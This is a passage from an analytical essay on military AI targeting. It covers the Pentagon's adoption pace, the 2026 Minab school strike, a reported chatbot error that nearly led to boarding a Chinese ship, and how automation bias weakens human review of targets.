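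"Generate" could cover two very different kinds of work, which the published figures do not separate. A model might search old intelligence files and rank known missile bases by importance, a task similar to DART's sorting of cargo. It might also infer from scattered reports that a particular building is a headquarters, which the critics thought machines would do badly.

The military's main argument for AI is speed. The Jerusalem Post's *US nearly launches military operation over AI-generated information* reports that officials say AI can speed up decisions about which targets to strike and which forces to move. They also fear falling behind China. Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, promised in January 2026 to "unleash experimentation" and "eliminate bureaucratic barriers".

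This argument has some merit. An enemy's mobile missile launcher may stay in one place for less than an hour, so a slow staff will strike empty ground or miss the launcher altogether. Intelligence agencies also collect far more material than their analysts can read, so information that could prevent a mistake may go unread. Kane and Chaudhry criticise the Pentagon's approach but agree that many of the barriers it removed should have gone long ago.

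They object that testing has not kept pace. The Pentagon's strategy requires it to adopt leading models within 30 days of their release. In May it increased the number of companies allowed to supply such models to its most secret networks from one to eight, without a matching increase in the staff and facilities for evaluating the models. It also missed its July deadline for demonstrating its main AI projects.

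### The hearing of September 2026

Witnesses made a related argument to Congress on 16 September. Oliverio (2026), in *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*, reports that they doubted whether human approval was enough to keep people in control of decisions made with AI. Their argument applies the critics' fifth premise to a system in which an officer must still approve decisions.

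The objection depends on how many people check the targets. A thousand targets in 24 hours is one every 86 seconds, far too fast for one officer. But if a careful check takes 30 minutes, 1,000 targets need 500 hours of work, or about 42 people on 12-hour shifts, and 5,000 targets need about 210 people. A large headquarters could find that many if it made checking a priority, and it could check fixed targets before the war began.

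So volume alone does not make human review impossible, but it does make review take more staff time, and there will be pressure to cut back on it. The witnesses' point is stronger for targets that appear during the fighting, because the staff cannot check them in advance and they may soon move.

### The school at Minab

In the first weeks of the war, a deadly strike hit a school in Minab, in southern Iran, and quickly became part of the dispute over the Pentagon's use of AI in targeting. The Pentagon used Claude and Maven in the campaign, but that does not show that either system selected the school or that an officer relied on them in approving the strike.

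A school can come under attack because a person or a program misreads a photograph, the coordinates are wrong, or the weapon misses. An old record may also list the building under an earlier use, which could mislead both an analyst and a language model. Or an officer may know that the building is a school and order the strike anyway. Some of these would be failures of software, and others would be failures of people or weapons.

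To determine what role AI played, if any, an investigator would need the target's history: who or what first put it on a list, which records they used, and what the people who approved it saw. Without that history, the claims that AI caused the strike and that it had no part in it are both allegations. The Minab strike, if it was an error, shows how much harm a targeting error can do, but it is not yet evidence for or against the critics' account of how such programs fail.

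### A false report about a Chinese ship

AI's role is much clearer in another incident from the same war, although the evidence comes from anonymous sources. Lillis and Cohen (2026) first reported the incident for CNN on 18 September, in *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*. That spring, an intelligence report had circulated in the US military claiming that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying parts for a nuclear weapons programme.

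Ynet's *AI error nearly led US to seize Chinese ship* (2026) summarises how CNN's sources explained the mistake:

1. An analyst at Special Operations Command entered intelligence about the ship's cargo manifest into a chatbot.
2. The chatbot combined public information with classified intercepts and misidentified the cargo.
3. The analyst used AI again to put the result into the standard format of an intelligence report.
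4. The analyst circulated the report, and the military prepared to intercept the ship.

Armed personnel were getting ready to board and aircraft were already in the air when officials looked at the intelligence report more closely. They found the chatbot's error and called off the operation, according to The Straits Times' *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026). One source said the intelligence report was "entirely false" and "almost started a war".

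That last judgment is one person's opinion, and nobody can know how China would have responded. CNN could not find out what the ship was really carrying, or whether the chatbot was a commercial or government product. The Pentagon did not respond to CNN's questions. The story relies on four sources, but there is no official finding to compare it with.

If the account is right, it closely matches the critics' fourth premise, because the program gave a wrong answer with no sign that it was wrong. The formatting made this worse, because officers are used to trusting documents that look like that one. MYCIN's conclusions at least came with certainty factors and a reasoning trace. In a finished report, a chatbot's guess about a line in a cargo manifest can look the same as a conclusion several analysts have checked.

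Analysts made serious mistakes about weapons long before they had chatbots. In 2002 American intelligence agencies wrongly judged that Iraq was rebuilding its nuclear weapons programme, and that error helped start a war. One near miss shows how quickly a single analyst can now turn a mistake into an official-looking document, but not whether AI makes such mistakes more common.

### Automation bias and human review

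Automation bias means accepting a machine's output when other evidence counts against it. The term is often used loosely for any harmful reliance on a computer, but the narrower meaning matters here, because an operator who has no other evidence cannot weigh it. The cases compare as follows:

| Case | Was the machine's output wrong? | Did people catch the error in time? |
|---|---|---|
| *Vincennes*, 1988 | No, Aegis recorded the climb correctly | No, the crew's own error went uncorrected |
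| Patriot, 2003 | Yes, it classified two aircraft as missiles | No |
| Minab, 2026 | Not established | Not established |
| Chinese ship, 2026 | Yes, according to CNN's sources | Yes, shortly before the boarding |

The crew of the *Vincennes* trusted each other over the computer, which is the opposite of what automation bias predicts. A better example of that bias comes from the *Sides*, 18 miles away. Two of its crew recalled judging that the aircraft was carrying pilgrims to Mecca, and its captain, David Carlson, decided that it was no threat to his ship. According to Cox, Carlson correctly concluded that it was an airliner but did not say so over the radio, because he assumed that Aegis gave the *Vincennes* a better picture than his own.

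The Patriot crews trusted the software because the Army had trained them to. It is less certain that this was automation bias in the strict sense. According to The Cove, the Tornado's crew died three minutes after the system classified their aircraft as a missile, so the soldiers had some time to think. But they had little to go on beyond a missile symbol and no transponder reply. Telling them to be more sceptical would not have helped much without also giving them a way to check the classification.

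The analyst in the Chinese ship case could have compared the chatbot's answer with the original manifest. Not doing so looks more like automation bias, or simply haste. Research on language models suggests the problem is common. Washington Technology's *The real danger of military AI isn't killer robots* (2026) describes work at the Wharton business school that found people who use these models spend less and less time checking the results. Some relied on an answer even when they knew it was wrong, which the researchers called "cognitive surrender". A Princeton study found that a popular chatbot's default way of talking raised users' confidence without bringing them closer to the truth.

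These studies did not test targeting staffs, who have training and much more at stake. Military users may be more careful than the average chatbot user, or they may be more tired. But even a moderate loss of care would matter at Maven's scale. Suppose 20 of 1,000 proposed targets are wrong. Reviewers who catch 90% of the errors will let two through. If they have come to trust the software and catch only 30%, they will let 14 through, although in both cases an officer has approved every target that passed review.

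Adding a second reviewer helps only if that person can see something the first did not. Two officers who read the same summary, based on the same outdated record, will probably make the same mistake, just as two escorts repeating one radar track add no evidence. The officials who stopped the boarding looked past the finished report and examined how the analyst had produced it. They also had time to do this, because intercepting a ship takes much longer than an aircraft's ten-mile flight.
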